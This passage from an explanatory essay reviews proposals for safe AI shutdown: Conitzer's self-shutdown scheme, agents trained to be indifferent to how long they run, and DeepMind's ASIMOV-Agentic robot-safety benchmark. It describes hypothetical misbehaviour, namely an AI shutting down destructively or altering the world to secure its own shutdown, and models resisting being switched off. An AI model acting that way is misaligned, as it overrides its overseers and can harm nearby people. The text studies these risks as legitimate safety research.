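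Conitzer is frank about what could go wrong. The AI might shut itself down in a destructive way, or change the world first to make sure the shutdown succeeded. It might waste its time looking for a way out. People might come to depend on it just before it found one. His sketch of a proof that the scheme works needs four strong assumptions:

- Every dangerous ability comes with a way out that a slightly weaker AI could already use.
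- Developers increase the AI's abilities in steps small enough to test such a weaker AI first.
- That AI really does press the button immediately.
- People then stop building stronger ones.

The last assumption looks the weakest. A company whose AI keeps switching itself off has an obvious incentive to strengthen the inner enclosure and try again, and each time it does so, it delays the shutdown that is meant to act as a safety valve. A robot that shuts down as soon as it can might also do so on a staircase or while carrying a patient. Conitzer wants the AI to shut down gracefully, but a robot would have to reach a safe state first, and the AI would need a reason to do so.

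A gentler version trains the AI to have no preference about how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained software agents to collect coins on a grid where pressing a button extends the game. The agents learned to choose at random between a short game and a long one, while still collecting coins efficiently in either. Such an agent has no reason to resist shutdown, but Thorstad objects that this indifference makes it less useful. If a short game yields one coin and a long one yields ten, it averages 5.5 coins, while an ordinary agent collects ten. A robot trained this way might also have no reason to go to its charger, so its designers would have to add a fixed rule to recharge when the battery is low.

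### Testing whether a robot will refuse and ask

Google DeepMind has taken a more practical route by testing whether the model in charge of a robot knows when to refuse or stop. With its new robot models of July 2026, it introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it tests four abilities:

- refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits
- triggering a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close
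- keeping the movement model away from tasks that it can't do or that are unlike its training
- asking a human for help when an instruction or a scene is ambiguous

Asking for help corresponds to waiting for the human's decision in the off-switch game, and it depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty. A good score would need to count unnecessary requests as well as missed ones, because a robot that asks about everything uses up its supervisors' time, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

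Parada's announcement gives no scores on the new benchmark. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the new reasoning model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. The model halts a humanoid when someone is close and restarts it by itself once the area is clear, so a safe restart depends on the model detecting everyone nearby.

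The model shouldn't be the only protection. In tests reported in the same announcement, it misjudged the timing of key events in videos, such as when to stop pouring coffee, by 0.96 seconds on average. Those tests didn't measure how fast it detects people, but a person walking briskly covers about a metre and a half in that time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the model's official description, tells users not to use it for safety-critical work, including any in which a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

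*ARC* (2026) calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because it tests the model and doesn't certify a whole robot for a particular site. It also cites an earlier benchmark in the series, on which every leading model it names broke physical safety constraints at least 30 per cent of the time. Those models, among them GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are more than a year old, so the figure is weak evidence about the robots people are building today. A more lasting gap is that none of the four abilities covers whether the model lets a person switch the robot off, which Palisade tested.
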